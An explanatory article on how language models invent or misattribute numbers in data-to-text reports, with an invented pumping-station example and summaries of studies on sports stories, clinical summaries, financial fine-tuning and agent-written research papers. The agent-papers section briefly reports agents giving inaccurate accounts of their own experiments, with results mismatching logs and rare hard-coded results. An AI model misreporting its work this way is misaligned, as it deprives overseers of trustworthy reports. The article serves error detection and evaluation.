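# Detecting invented or misattributed numbers in model-written technical reports

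## What can be wrong with a number in a report

Data-to-text generation automatically produces prose from structured data such as tables, logs or sensor readings. Weather services use it to turn forecast values into text, and hospital researchers have used it to summarise monitor traces for doctors. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) distinguishes it from tasks like summarising articles because its input is not, or not only, language. For decades engineers wrote the rules of such systems by hand. Large language models, which learn to write from large amounts of text, now do the same work with much less engineering. They also get some of the numbers wrong, in sentences that read as smoothly as the correct ones, so finding the errors requires comparing the text with the data.

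### Channels and operators

*Making effective use of healthcare data using data-to-text technology* (Pauws, Gatt and colleagues, 2018) describes BabyTalk BT45, an older system with hand-written rules that summarised 45 minutes of data on babies in neonatal intensive care. The chapter's example uses five measurements: heart rate, blood oxygen saturation, mean blood pressure, core temperature and toe temperature. Over three minutes, the core temperature stayed at 37.5 °C and the toe temperature at 36 °C. BT45's rules gave both facts a low importance and dropped them, then ordered the remaining events, grouped them into sentences and chose the words. In a system like this, the rules decide which value goes with which name, whereas a language model writes names and numbers as it writes any other words, and nothing in the procedure forces it to attach 37.5 °C to the core temperature.

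A correct value can easily end up beside the wrong name when a system has many similar labels. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant, now running at two gas power plants, for the operators who monitor them. After an alarm or an emergency shutdown, fixed software retrieves the relevant part of the plant's control logic and a language model explains it. At one site the control logic contains 120,742 signals, and in a single controller the block name RUNG_1 recurs in more than 150 places. Fu and Gabriel guarantee the retrieved evidence but not the model's wording, which they say may contain errors.

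In other industrial uses, the model handles more of the numbers. Language models can merge sensor data, diagnoses and maintenance records into finished analysis reports, according to *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025). In control rooms, according to *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026), they currently work best as backup assistants rather than running the plant. If so, the immediate danger is that a person acts on a wrong sentence.

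### Why a wrong number goes unnoticed

A wrong bearing temperature is harder to notice than a misspelled word because it still looks like a bearing temperature. *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on number entry, points out that people who need a calculator don't know precisely what result to expect, so they are likely to miss a typing error. Its authors' laboratory work suggests that about 3.5% of the numbers people type are wrong without their noticing. An operator reading a summary is in much the same position as the calculator's user, since a summary is meant to save the reader from going through the data.

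People miss many errors even when they check carefully. In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned participants to three ways of checking typed data, and checking by eye left 14 times as many errors in the data set. Thomson and Reiter (2020) studied a case closer to the present problem, machine-written basketball stories, in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*. They paid three annotators, all of whom followed basketball and had passed a qualifying test, to search 21 stories for errors at roughly 25 minutes a story. A majority of the three agreed on 184 wrong numbers, but for 42 of those the third annotator had marked nothing. When Thomson and Reiter inspected disagreements of this sort, they concluded that in most cases the annotator had missed an error. An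 operator in the middle of a shift will presumably do worse than these annotators, whose whole task was to find mistakes.

There is also some evidence on busy professionals, though it concerns medical content rather than sensor values. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation, published by Biro and colleagues in 2025, in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Physicians sent 35 to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to the clinical reference service Epocrates. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that all but one physician let at least one error through. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which tested several models, concludes more generally that whether an error counts as one in practice depends as much on the reader's habits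 and thresholds as on the text.

### Two pumps and six claims

An invented pumping station illustrates the errors. It has two pumps, each with three channels: the pressure at its outlet (discharge pressure), the temperature of the bearing that supports its shaft, and its flow. The data for one shift are below.

| | Pump A | Pump B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean discharge pressure | 6.2 bar | 4.8 bar |
| Maximum discharge pressure | 6.8 bar | 5.3 bar |
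| Mean bearing temperature | 64.0 °C | 58.3 °C |
| Maximum bearing temperature | 71.4 °C | 64.0 °C |
| Mean flow | 118 m³/h | 96 m³/h |

Each cell in the table, with its row and column labels, is a source record, meaning an entry in the data that could support a claim. A language model receives the table and writes a shift report containing six numbers.

| | Claim in the report | Status |
|---|---|---|
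| 1 | Pump A's discharge pressure averaged 6.2 bar | Correct |
| 2 | Pump B's bearing temperature peaked at 71.4 °C | Wrong: this is pump A's maximum |
| 3 | Pump A's bearing temperature peaked at 64.0 °C | Wrong: this is pump A's mean, and also pump B's maximum |
| 4 | Pump B's flow averaged 104 m³/h | Wrong: invented |
| 5 | Together the pumps delivered 214 m³/h | Correct sum |
| 6 | Pump A's discharge pressure was 29% above pump B's | Correct ratio |

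None of the six looks odd. An operator who believes claims 2 and 3 will conclude that pump B is running hot and send someone to inspect the wrong machine.

### The fields of a numeric claim

A numeric claim is a number together with what the text says it is. It has five fields: channel, statistic, time window, unit and value. Any one of them can be wrong while the other four are right, as some spoiled versions of claim 1 show.

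| Field | Spoiled version of claim 1 | What the data give |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | *Pump B's* discharge pressure averaged 6.2 bar | 6.2 bar belongs to pump A |
| Statistic | Pump A's discharge pressure *peaked at* 6.2 bar | 6.2 bar is the mean; the maximum is 6.8 |
| Time window | Pump A's discharge pressure averaged 6.2 bar *in the last hour* | 6.2 bar is the mean for the whole shift |
| Unit | Pump A's discharge pressure averaged 6.2 *psi* | 6.2 bar is about 90 psi |
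| Value | Pump A's discharge pressure averaged *6.5* bar | The mean is 6.2 bar |

In four of the five rows, the digits match the data exactly. A reader who searched the data for each number could catch only the error in the last row.

Units receive less attention than the other fields. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) studied newspaper corrections and found that unit errors were a characteristic category that existing benchmarks for language-model errors do not focus on. Because they studied human writing, their results do not show how often models make unit errors.

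Real sentences often leave fields out. BT45's summary contained the clause "mean BM rose to 40", where BM is the label for the blood-pressure channel. The clause gives no unit, and the reader has to infer the time window from the previous sentence. The word "mean" is easy to misread because it is part of the channel's name (mean blood pressure) and does not indicate an average over the period. A clinician fills all this in without thinking, but a checking program has to recover it from context or leave the field open.

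Annotators also can't always tell which field is wrong. Thomson and Reiter describe a basketball player who scored 14 points with 1 rebound, in a game where another player had 30 and 6. If the story gives the first player 30 points and 6 rebounds, an annotator can mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter told annotators to choose the reading that needed the fewest corrections, which here is the wrong name. That rule doesn't resolve claim 2, which becomes true if one changes either 71.4 to 64.0 or pump B to pump A. Anyone counting errors needs a convention for this, and two studies with different conventions will get different counts from the same text.

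### Invented, misattributed and wrongly derived numbers

People often call all such mistakes "numerical hallucinations". *Benford's Curse* (2025) notes that the term has no universally accepted definition and covers miscounting, faulty copying, substitution and fabrication. That is too broad for checking, because a test that catches one of these mistakes can miss another.

A misattributed number is a value that exists in the data but belongs to a different channel, statistic, run or time from the one given in the report. Claim 2 is a clear example. In claim 3, 64.0 could be pump A's mean described as a peak (wrong statistic) or pump B's maximum attributed to pump A (wrong channel). The second explanation seems more likely because claims 2 and 3 together swap the two pumps' maxima. We can't tell from the text how the model arrived at 64.0, but a checker can reject the claim without knowing.

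Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, collected real cases from scientific papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method, but the agent's files record that figure for the baseline. Another gave 0.045 as a method's error, but the value in the files was a standard deviation from a different run, so two fields were wrong. A number can be given the wrong role even in a two-sentence alarm message. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, had small language models explain why a reading had departed from its expected level. Two of the explanations gave 40 seconds as the time a value had been stuck, but in the evidence it was the time between the first trigger and the detector's decision.

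An invented number is a reported value with no source in the data the model was given and no valid derivation from it. Claim 4 is an example, because 104 appears nowhere in the table and pump B's mean flow was 96 m³/h. We can be sure that 104 was invented only because the example was constructed that way. In practice, a checker can establish only that it did not find the number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled six of the claims they examined "not found" and did not call any of them fabricated. Some quoted earlier literature, some appeared to be quantities that the agent had calculated while writing and never saved, and some had no candidate source at all. Similarly, if the model in our example had access to the minute-by-minute log, it might have got 104 by averaging pump B's flow over the last two hours, and the error would then be in the time window.

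A coincidental match is a wrong number that happens to equal an unrelated value in the data. In one of the agents' papers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced a reported overhead multiplier of 1.57 to a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. They classified it as "wrong source" because the value occurs in the files, though it is hard to believe that the agent meant to report a timer. If the pumping station's log had contained an alarm code 104, claim 4 would also have had a coincidental match, but its number would still have been invented.

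Some correct numbers do not appear in the data because they are derived from it, for example as a sum, difference, average or percentage change. Claims 5 and 6 are both derived correctly: 118 + 96 = 214, and (6.2 − 4.8) / 4.8 = 0.292, or 29%. The arithmetic can be wrong. *Think Fast, Talk Smart* (2026) gives an example in which a model summarising data from a wearable device told the user that a night of 5 h 47 min was "down 1h 38m" from average. The average was 6 h 56 min, so the shortfall was 1 h 9 min. The inputs can also be wrong. Adding claim 4's invented 104 to pump A's 118 would give a combined flow of 222 m³/h, which is the wrong flow even though the addition is correct. The model can also choose the wrong base for a percentage. Dividing by pump A's pressure instead of pump B's would give 23% instead of 29%. Like an invented number, a wrongly derived one has no valid derivation, but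 the text usually indicates what went into it, so a program can redo the calculation.

All these definitions judge a statement against the data. Thomson and Reiter instead counted a statement as an error only if it was false in the world, so a lucky guess about a team's next opponent was not an error, even when the system had no information about it. They thought this was closer to what users want. Their definition is hard to apply to sensor reports, because there is usually no second measurement to consult. But checking only against the data misses instrument faults. If pump A's bearing probe reads five degrees low, a report that repeats the low figure passes. Fault detectors, which work on the readings themselves, are meant to find the bad probe.

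### Two kinds of recall, and precision

A checker can flag a number as wrong, certify it as correctly sourced, or leave it undecided. Suppose a day's reports contain 50 numbers, 10 of them wrong, and a checker sorts them like this.

| | Wrong numbers | Correct numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Certified | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Undecided | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 50 |

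Error recall is the share of wrong numbers that the checker flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Certification recall is the share of correctly sourced numbers that it confirms, here 18 of 40, or 45%. Precision is the share of the checker's verdicts that are right, and it needs to be labeled with the type of verdict. Here, flag precision is 6 of 8, or 75%, and certification precision is 18 of 20, or 90%. A plant that treated every uncertified number as an error would catch 8 of the 10 wrong numbers but also reject 22 correct ones, which would lower flag precision to 8 of 30, or 27%.

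Papers use "recall" for both of the first two measures. Thomson and Reiter report a recall of 0.343 on number errors for an automatic metric they tested, meaning that it found about a third of the wrong numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report a recall of 0.34 for the strict setting of their own checker on held-out papers, meaning that it confirmed about a third of the right numbers. Their figure alone doesn't show how many wrong numbers the checker accepted. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for descriptions of time series, uses "recall" for the share of numbers in a reference description that also appear in the model's description. This measures how complete the model's description is, not how well a checker works.

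The precision of a checker's flags depends on how common errors are. The checker in the table flags 60% of wrong numbers and 5% of correct ones. At those rates, if only 10 of 1,000 numbers are wrong, it will raise 6 true flags and about 50 false ones, so its precision will be around 11%.

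## Which errors models make, and how often

In the example above, 1% of the numbers in the plant's reports were wrong, and 11% of the checker's flags were correct. If a third of the numbers were wrong, about 86% of its flags would be correct. Anyone choosing a checker therefore needs some idea of how often the model gets numbers wrong, and in what way.

The measurements below come from basketball stories, research papers, patient monitoring, short descriptions of time series, conflict data and company finances. None comes from plant telemetry, the readings that a plant's instruments send to its control room. The error rates vary widely, partly because the models had different tasks. Some copied a value from a table, some calculated one from raw readings, and some had no data for the sentence they were writing.

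### Basketball stories

In 2020, Thomson and Reiter annotated 21 stories, seven from each of three neural systems built specifically to turn the statistics of a basketball game into a story. The stories averaged 289 words and contained 418 errors in total, about 20 per story. These included 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names and 80 wrong words, such as "out-scored" for a team that had scored less than its opponent.

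A year later, Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, counted 474 number errors in 60 stories by the same three systems. Only 270 were in digits, while 130 were spelled-out numbers, 34 were "a" or "an" meaning one, and 26 were ordinals. A checker that searched only for digits would miss about two in five of the errors.

Some of the 474 numbers were miscopied. For example, a player had 20 points in a story but 10 in the game's statistics. Others were miscalculated. The data contained the score for each quarter but not the half-time score, so systems had to add two quarters to report it, and they often got the sum wrong. Thomson and Reiter describe both kinds of error as common but don't give a count for each.

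Their counts don't show how many numbers were misattributed either. Because annotators chose the reading with the fewest corrections, a player with someone else's statistics usually counts as one wrong name and no wrong numbers. Some of the 317 name errors in the 60 stories are therefore misattributed numbers. Many others came from the sentence announcing the next game, which usually ends a basketball story. The systems had no data about that game, so the opponent and day they generated were usually wrong. Wrong days of the week alone account for 128 errors.

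These rates are out of date. Number errors had already fallen from 10.4 per story in the oldest of the three systems to 5.5 in the newest, which grouped each player's statistics together before writing. The general-purpose language models that write reports today are far larger, and many can run code to do their arithmetic. Still, miscopied numbers, miscalculations and guesses used to fill gaps all appear in studies of newer models.

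### Research papers written by AI agents

The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined come from a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*. Nine AI agents each received fifteen recent papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each paper, the agent had to think of a follow-up study, run the experiments on a computer and write up the results. A language model then judged the 135 submissions. It first checked whether each write-up matched the work done, and only 21 passed that check.

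The judge rarely found outright cheating. Criteria about results typed directly into the code failed 1% of the time, while criteria about whether reported numbers matched the recorded outputs failed 38% of the time. Many of the mismatches were small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the log showed 320, and another reported ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine.

The benchmark is useful for studying numbers because its release includes each agent's whole working folder, with the paper's source text, code, settings, logs and every result file. A reader can check where a number came from as well as whether it is right. Many plants keep a similar record in their historian, the database that stores past readings.

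Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction mistakes, leaving 211 reported results.

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the right result | 158 |
| Wrong source: the value occurs in the files, but only for something else | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |

Of the 53 numbers that lacked support, 47 (89%) had a wrong source. The researchers had oversampled numbers that their own checker had certified. After they reweighted the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, the wrong-source share was 81%.

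The overall error rate also needs this correction. In the raw sample, 53 of 211 numbers (25%) lacked support. That rate is probably too low, because numbers the checker certified were mostly right. The weighted figures for the eight papers in the held-out sample imply that about a third of the numbers had no proper source. That estimate is based on only 60 labeled results, so the true share could be quite different.

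The error rate also varies widely between agents. The judge marked none of the number-tracing criteria as failed for OpenAI's astra-6, 14% for Anthropic's opus-5.5, and 58% for both Anthropic's opus-5 and the open-weight model kimi-k3. The judge was itself an OpenAI model and might have favored OpenAI's agents, but when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a Claude model re-judge 30 submissions, it also found OpenAI's agents the cleanest, although it was more lenient overall. Agents that ran for longer had worse scores on average, but this link disappeared after the researchers controlled for agent and task.

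### How real values end up in the wrong place

The 47 wrong-source numbers fall into a few patterns. The table pairs one example of each, including the three already described (0.045, 0.9992 and 1.57), with an invented equivalent from the pumping station.

| Pattern | In an agent's paper | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | A standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.045, given as a method's error | Pump A's mean bearing temperature, given as its peak |
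| Wrong method | The baseline's fidelity of 0.9992, given to the new method | Pump A's peak temperature, given to pump B |
| Wrong averaging | The error from one run, given as the average of three | Pump B's flow at 14:00, given as the shift average |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144, given to the version using raw input when it belongs to another version | Pressure with both pumps running, given for pump A running alone |
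| Unrelated line | A duration of 1.57 seconds, given as an overhead multiplier | An alarm code, given as a flow |
| Setting | A training setting of 0.1000, given as a result | An alarm limit, given as a measured temperature |

Reporting one run's result as the average is a serious error because results vary with the random starting point, called the seed, and that run may have been lucky. Researchers repeat experiments with different seeds for this reason. A plant log offers many more chances to make the same mistake, since any reading from the shift could be reported as the average.

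Mistaking settings for measurements may be a bigger problem in a plant than in a research folder. A control system stores setpoints and alarm limits alongside the readings, often under very similar names, and a working controller keeps the reading close to the setpoint. If a report gives pump A's pressure as 6.0 bar because that is its setpoint, when the gauge shows 6.2, the number will look reasonable. We don't know how often models make this error.

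### Could the agents have made the numbers up?

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly attached real results to the wrong thing. The 47-to-6 split in the labels is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because an incorrect value counts as "wrong source" if it occurs anywhere in the agent's files, and those files contain so many numbers that almost any value does. When the researchers shifted reported numbers slightly to make them certainly wrong, 88% of the shifted values still matched an entry in the files, or 72% when long arrays and other bulk data were excluded.

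If the agents had made up all 53 unsupported numbers, then at those rates between 38 and 47 would have matched something in the files by coincidence. An annotator following the rules would have labeled those numbers "wrong source".

The examples suggest that chance doesn't explain all the matches. The 0.9992 was the same measurement on the baseline, and the 0.144 was the same kind of error in a neighboring version of the experiment. Chance would presumably produce more matches to timers and stray log lines, which the researchers say account for only a few cases. But they don't count the cases in each pattern, and a folder of near-identical experiments will also produce some related-looking matches by chance. Most of the 47 are probably real misattributions, but the exact share is uncertain.

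Whether a model mixed up a number or invented it matters less for building a checker than for explaining the errors, because searching the files for the value would miss most of these numbers either way. The difference does matter to an engineer who wants to fix the cause, because better labels in the data might prevent mix-ups but would do less to prevent invented numbers.

The study is also limited to one benchmark in computational science, and both annotators belonged to the research team. It excluded whole numbers because most of them are counts, indices and years. But in plant reports, whole numbers are often measurements, so the study would have excluded both the pumping station's invented 104 m³/h and its correct 214 m³/h.

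### Peaks, averages and time windows

The agents mostly reported results that code had already calculated. A model that summarizes raw readings also has to find the peak, work out the average and get the times right.

Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, had models write daily summaries of heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, activity and sleep data from 56 people living at home with dementia. One summary gave the day's peak systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two usual figures) as 150 mmHg, with high readings from 13:00 to 13:30. The actual peak was 188 mmHg at 14:36, and very high readings continued until 17:55.

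The summary gave the pressure as 150, but the high readings that Shukla and colleagues list for that afternoon run from 173 to 188. The 150 may have been a real reading from another time of day, or invented. The summary was right that the pressure was abnormal, since the study's limit was 140, but a clinician reading it would have thought a severe episode lasting hours was mild and brief.

This is a single case, and the study doesn't give a rate of wrong values. It measured how many abnormal events the summaries mentioned across 100 patient-days. Four open models, with 3 to 27 billion parameters, mentioned at most 2.1% of the abnormal values when given the raw readings, and between 19% and 37% when given averages, minimums and maximums calculated in advance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from plots, reached 46%, but it is a much stronger model, so the plots may not be the reason. In one of the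 missed cases, the pressure reached 177 and the summary said it "remained within normal limits", an error that a checker looking only at numbers would miss because the sentence contains none.

*CaTS-Bench* gives accuracy figures, but for a simpler task. Models described a single channel, about 27 values long on average, from the numbers and a plot. The table shows how often the statistics they chose to mention were within 5% of the true value.

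| Model | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 84.2% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 48.8% | 79.2% | 61.4% |
| QwenVL | 49.6% | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| QwenVL, writing code to calculate | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.3% |

All the models that worked without code did worse on means than on maximums. A model can pick the maximum from the values it is given, but it usually has to calculate the mean. The two QwenVL rows are the most informative because they use the same underlying model. Letting it write a program reduced the share of wrong means from about half to 1.5%.

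These are old models, and current ones probably do better. However, the 5% tolerance in *CaTS-Bench* is generous by plant standards. If pump A's pressure averaged 6.2 bar and a report gave 6.5, the error would be 4.8% and the claim would count as correct. A reported peak bearing temperature of 68 °C would also count as correct if the true peak was 71.4 °C.

Models also make mistakes when matching values to times. In another part of the benchmark, models saw a series of six values with the starting time and had to choose the value for a given later time. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.1 both chose correctly in 47% of cases when they had only the text. The question set excludes questions that another model had already answered correctly, so it contains mostly hard ones, and we can't infer that half the times in a shift report will be wrong. The result does suggest that a checker should test the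 time window separately, and not assume it is right because the value is.

An audit of hospital reports supports the same conclusion. *TRACER* (Durante, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors intensive-care patients through two cameras. Every minute, one model notes which of 15 actions are visible, such as a clinician touching the patient. Every hour, a language model writes a report from those notes and the medication log, citing the minutes when events happened. The researchers checked 153 claims from ten reports against the notes and the log, and found clear support for 129 (84%).

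| Type of error | Claims |
|---|---|
| Time range only partly right | 12 |
| Misleading rating of overall movement | 3 |
| Denial of an action that the notes record | 3 |
| Denial of a medication that the log records | 3 |
| The same false denial, repeated in another section | 3 |

Every claim that named a medication had the right drug, dose, route and minute. So in this small sample, the model copied individual log entries correctly but made mistakes when it condensed an hour of notes into a range such as "min 10–15". A shift report involves both copying and condensing, so it is reasonable to expect the same difference there, although most of the hospital claims concern actions rather than sensor readings.

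The audit treats the minute-by-minute notes as correct, but a model wrote those too, and it was 82% accurate on a separate set of test clips. If the notes record an action that never happened, the report can repeat it and pass. The same can happen in a plant, where a report can pass after repeating temperatures from a bearing probe that reads five degrees low.

### Several channels at once

A shift report usually covers many channels, and there is some evidence that models do worse on multi-channel data. Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Perception from Description*, asked models for specific statistics of 1,000 single-channel and 1,000 multi-channel series. GPT-5.4-nano, a small commercial model, came within 25% of the true value in 21% of multi-channel cases, compared with about 41% of single-channel cases, as implied by its overall rate of 31%. GPT-4o-mini's rate was similarly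 lower for multi-channel series, at 22% compared with about 40% for single-channel series.

Models may make more errors on multi-channel questions mainly because those questions included statistics that a person would also find harder, rather than because of the extra channels. Examples are how much of the variation across all channels a single common factor explains, and how far one channel lags behind a shared pattern.

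Feng and colleagues also had models write free descriptions of 2,000 series, and scored each numerical claim from 0 to 1 by how close it was to the correct value. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.31 and GPT-5.4-nano 0.27. Their own 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.40 after training on descriptions of statistics that code had calculated. We can't convert these scores into error rates because a near miss earns partial credit. A wrong description can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. For one five-channel series, GPT-5.4-nano described frequent structural changes and a raised risk of anomalies, when the computed statistics showed a stable system.

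None of this tests for the mistake in the pumping station's report, which gives pump A's peak temperature as pump B's. The benchmark measures whether a model can calculate a statistic, and a model that does this very well could still mix up the two pumps when it writes the sentence.

### Correct results for the wrong question

An agent that queries a database for its numbers can also mislead the reader even when it reports each result correctly. In *DataSTORM*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent generates questions about a large database, another turns them into queries, and a later stage writes a report. They tested it on 1.6 million records of conflicts and protests.

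Each record has four columns for the groups involved. One query for events with protesters might search two of those columns, while another searches all four. The two totals can differ widely, though each is correct for its own query. If a report labels both totals "events involving protesters", the reader will see a contradiction, or perhaps a trend that doesn't exist.

Liu and colleagues added a step that compares the queries and makes their definitions consistent. On ten topics, this raised a score for consistent definitions from 0.406 to 0.549, but evidently many inconsistencies remained.

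Plants have the same problem with running hours, because a pump's mean flow can be taken over the hours it ran or over the whole shift. If pump A ran for six hours of an eight-hour shift and averaged 118 m³/h while running, its average over the whole shift is 88.5 m³/h. Both are "the mean flow of pump A". If a report uses running hours for pump A and the whole shift for pump B, the two figures are not comparable and their sum has no clear meaning. A checker can catch this only if the source record states which definition it uses.

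### Numbers the model supplies from memory

Most of the errors described so far began with real data, but a study of financial summaries shows one way a model can produce a number without real data.

In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, by continuing its training on a smaller, specialized set of examples. One version received 1,000 examples of financial writing, and another received those plus 500 finance questions and 2,000 calculation exercises. Each version then summarized 240 financial texts, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from annual reports filed by US companies. Li and Liu checked the summaries for amounts of money that had no basis in the text.

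| Version | Summaries with an invented amount |
|---|---|
| Original model | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuned on financial writing | 82.5% |
| Fine-tuned on writing, questions and calculations | 90.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 98%, but its results give 90.8%. With either figure, training on arithmetic did not improve the model's choice of when to state a number. The original and fine-tuned models differed most when the source text contained no absolute amounts. The original model invented one in 0.8% of its summaries, and the fine-tuned versions did so in 90 to 100%.

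Li and Liu found that the fine-tuned models repeated the same amounts across unrelated companies, an error they call template injection. Stock phrases such as "USD 3.3 billion" and "operating cash flow of USD 1011 million" appeared in up to 37–50% of the models' outputs. The model seems to have learned that a financial summary includes a revenue figure and a cash-flow figure, and when the text didn't provide one, it inserted a familiar value. The basketball systems' guesses about the next game look like an earlier form of the same error.

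Li and Liu tested whether the amount of training, rather than its content, could explain the rise. They fine-tuned another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing, to match the total for the version with calculations. It invented amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, a lower rate than either of the other versions, but it often got stuck repeating a sentence, which left less room to invent anything. The comparison makes the amount of training an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that more examples of the same kind would make a model less likely to invent amounts.

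A similar error could occur in a plant where an engineer has fine-tuned a small model on several years of shift reports, nearly all of which mention pump B's flow. If the flow meter is offline one night and the value is missing from the table, the model might write "104 m³/h" because pump B's flow is usually about that. An operator would be especially unlikely to notice the invented number because it is what they expect to see.

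Li and Liu studied one small model and one fine-tuning method, and much of their training data was synthetic. Their rates are therefore weak evidence about a large model that receives instructions but no extra training, especially since the original Mistral model rarely invented amounts. Any plant could still adapt their design into a simple test by deleting a few cells from the table, running the model, and checking whether it reports the values as missing or fills them in.

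### Three ways to set up the pumping station

The station's engineers could give the model the finished table of means and maximums. It would then need to calculate only the occasional sum or percentage, so the poor averages in *CaTS-Bench* would be largely irrelevant. The most likely errors would be real values attributed to the wrong pump or statistic. The agent papers support this, because there too code had already calculated most of the results. But a table with ten cells is far simpler than a folder of experiments, so the error rate at the station could be much lower than one in three. None of these studies tests the harder case of a plant with forty similar pumps and hundreds of similarly named channels.

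They could instead give the model the minute-by-minute log. Six channels over an eight-hour shift produce 2,880 readings, roughly a hundred times as many as the average series in *CaTS-Bench* contains. The model is then much more likely to get averages and time windows wrong, unless it runs code. Wrong numbers will also often match a reading by chance, because a log of that size contains most of the values that would look plausible in a report.

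Plants could also fine-tune a small model on old reports. This may appeal to plants that cut their control networks off from the internet, because they can't send data to the largest commercial models. The main worry is that the model will report a stock value, particularly when an instrument fails. Whether it does would depend on the model and on how often the old reports recorded a value as missing.

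These three studies provide very little evidence about unit errors. Basketball scores have no units that a model could confuse, and many of the agents' results were ratios or relative errors. The studies therefore hardly cover the mistakes a model could make with data from a plant that records pressure in bar on one pump and psi on another.

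## Building a test set of known errors

A checker's flag precision is easier to measure than its recall. In the earlier table of 50 numbers, an engineer could work out the precision by looking up only the 8 flagged numbers. To find the 4 wrong numbers that the checker missed, the engineer would have to look up the other 42 as well. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a study of errors in data collected from scientific papers, points out that real data has no labels showing which values are wrong, so nobody can measure a detector's recall on it directly.

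Labels for the test set can come from people marking errors in real reports or from inserting known errors into correct ones. Marking real reports gives a more trustworthy recall figure, but it is expensive.

### Marking errors in real reports

Thomson and Reiter had basketball stories annotated using a procedure that others can copy. They recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. At first, some workers spent little time on the stories or returned nothing. The researchers then accepted only highly rated workers with a US bachelor's degree, paid about $20 an hour, and required workers to pass a test by finding at least 70% of the known errors in a story. Of the 18 who took the test, 10 made no effort, 4 tried and failed, and 1 passed but took no further work. The remaining three annotated all 21 stories.

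The annotators marked each error, corrected it and put it in one of six categories, shown here with equivalents from the pumping station.

| Category | At the pumping station |
|---|---|
| Incorrect number | "Pump B's flow averaged 104 m³/h" |
| Incorrect name | "Pump B" in front of pump A's readings |
| Incorrect word | "Pump A ran at a lower pressure than pump B" |
| Context error | "Pump A's bearing peaked at 71.4 °C. Discharge pressure averaged 4.8 bar." The pressure is pump B's, but readers will take it for pump A's |
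| Not checkable | "Pump B's flow was its lowest this year", when annotators have data for one shift |
| Other | A sentence that makes no sense |

Thomson and Reiter had tried more linguistic categories, such as "incorrect referring expression", but some annotators struggled with them.

The researchers combined the three sets of marks by removing trivial differences, correcting marks that broke the written rules, and then taking the majority opinion. Using five annotators instead of three made little difference. Each story cost about $30 (three payments of $8 plus Amazon's 20% fee) and took half an hour of a researcher's time.

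Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Thomson and Reiter's three annotators reached 0.79 on the type of error, probably after the researchers had corrected the marks that broke the rules. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of invented content in generated text and found that 27 did not report agreement.

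Crowd workers are unlikely to suit a plant, since they would not know what the channel names mean. Thomson and Reiter suggest hiring annotators for specialised subjects. For *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three of the researchers did the annotation themselves because they considered it too complex for crowd workers. A plant also has less need for annotators to vote, which discards any error that only one of them notices, because engineers who disagree about a bearing temperature can usually look it up.

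### False in the world, or not in the data

Annotators need to know what to compare the text with. Thomson and Reiter asked annotators to mark statements that were false in the real world, whereas under the definitions used for the pumping station, annotators compare statements with the data.

Thomson and Reiter thought that users care more about the truth, but they also had practical reasons for their choice. People who follow basketball can rely on what they know and on their usual websites, without checking whether each fact was in the system's input. The rule also counts fewer sensible inferences as errors. If the data records a home game for the Memphis Grizzlies, a system can reasonably write that the game took place in Memphis. That is always an error under the data rule, but under the world rule it is an error only in the rare case that the teams played elsewhere.

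The data rule makes a checker's job easier. One story gave a player 37 points over his last two games, when the true total was 33. A checker that has only the latest game's statistics can't tell that 37 is false, but it can tell that nothing in the data supports it. Reiter and Thomson (2020), in *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation*, set the world rule for a competition between checkers, so they let entrants use data that the writing systems had never seen. Most researchers prefer the data rule. Schmidtová and colleagues found only seven papers that compared text with outside knowledge, although in another 11 the basis for comparison was unclear.

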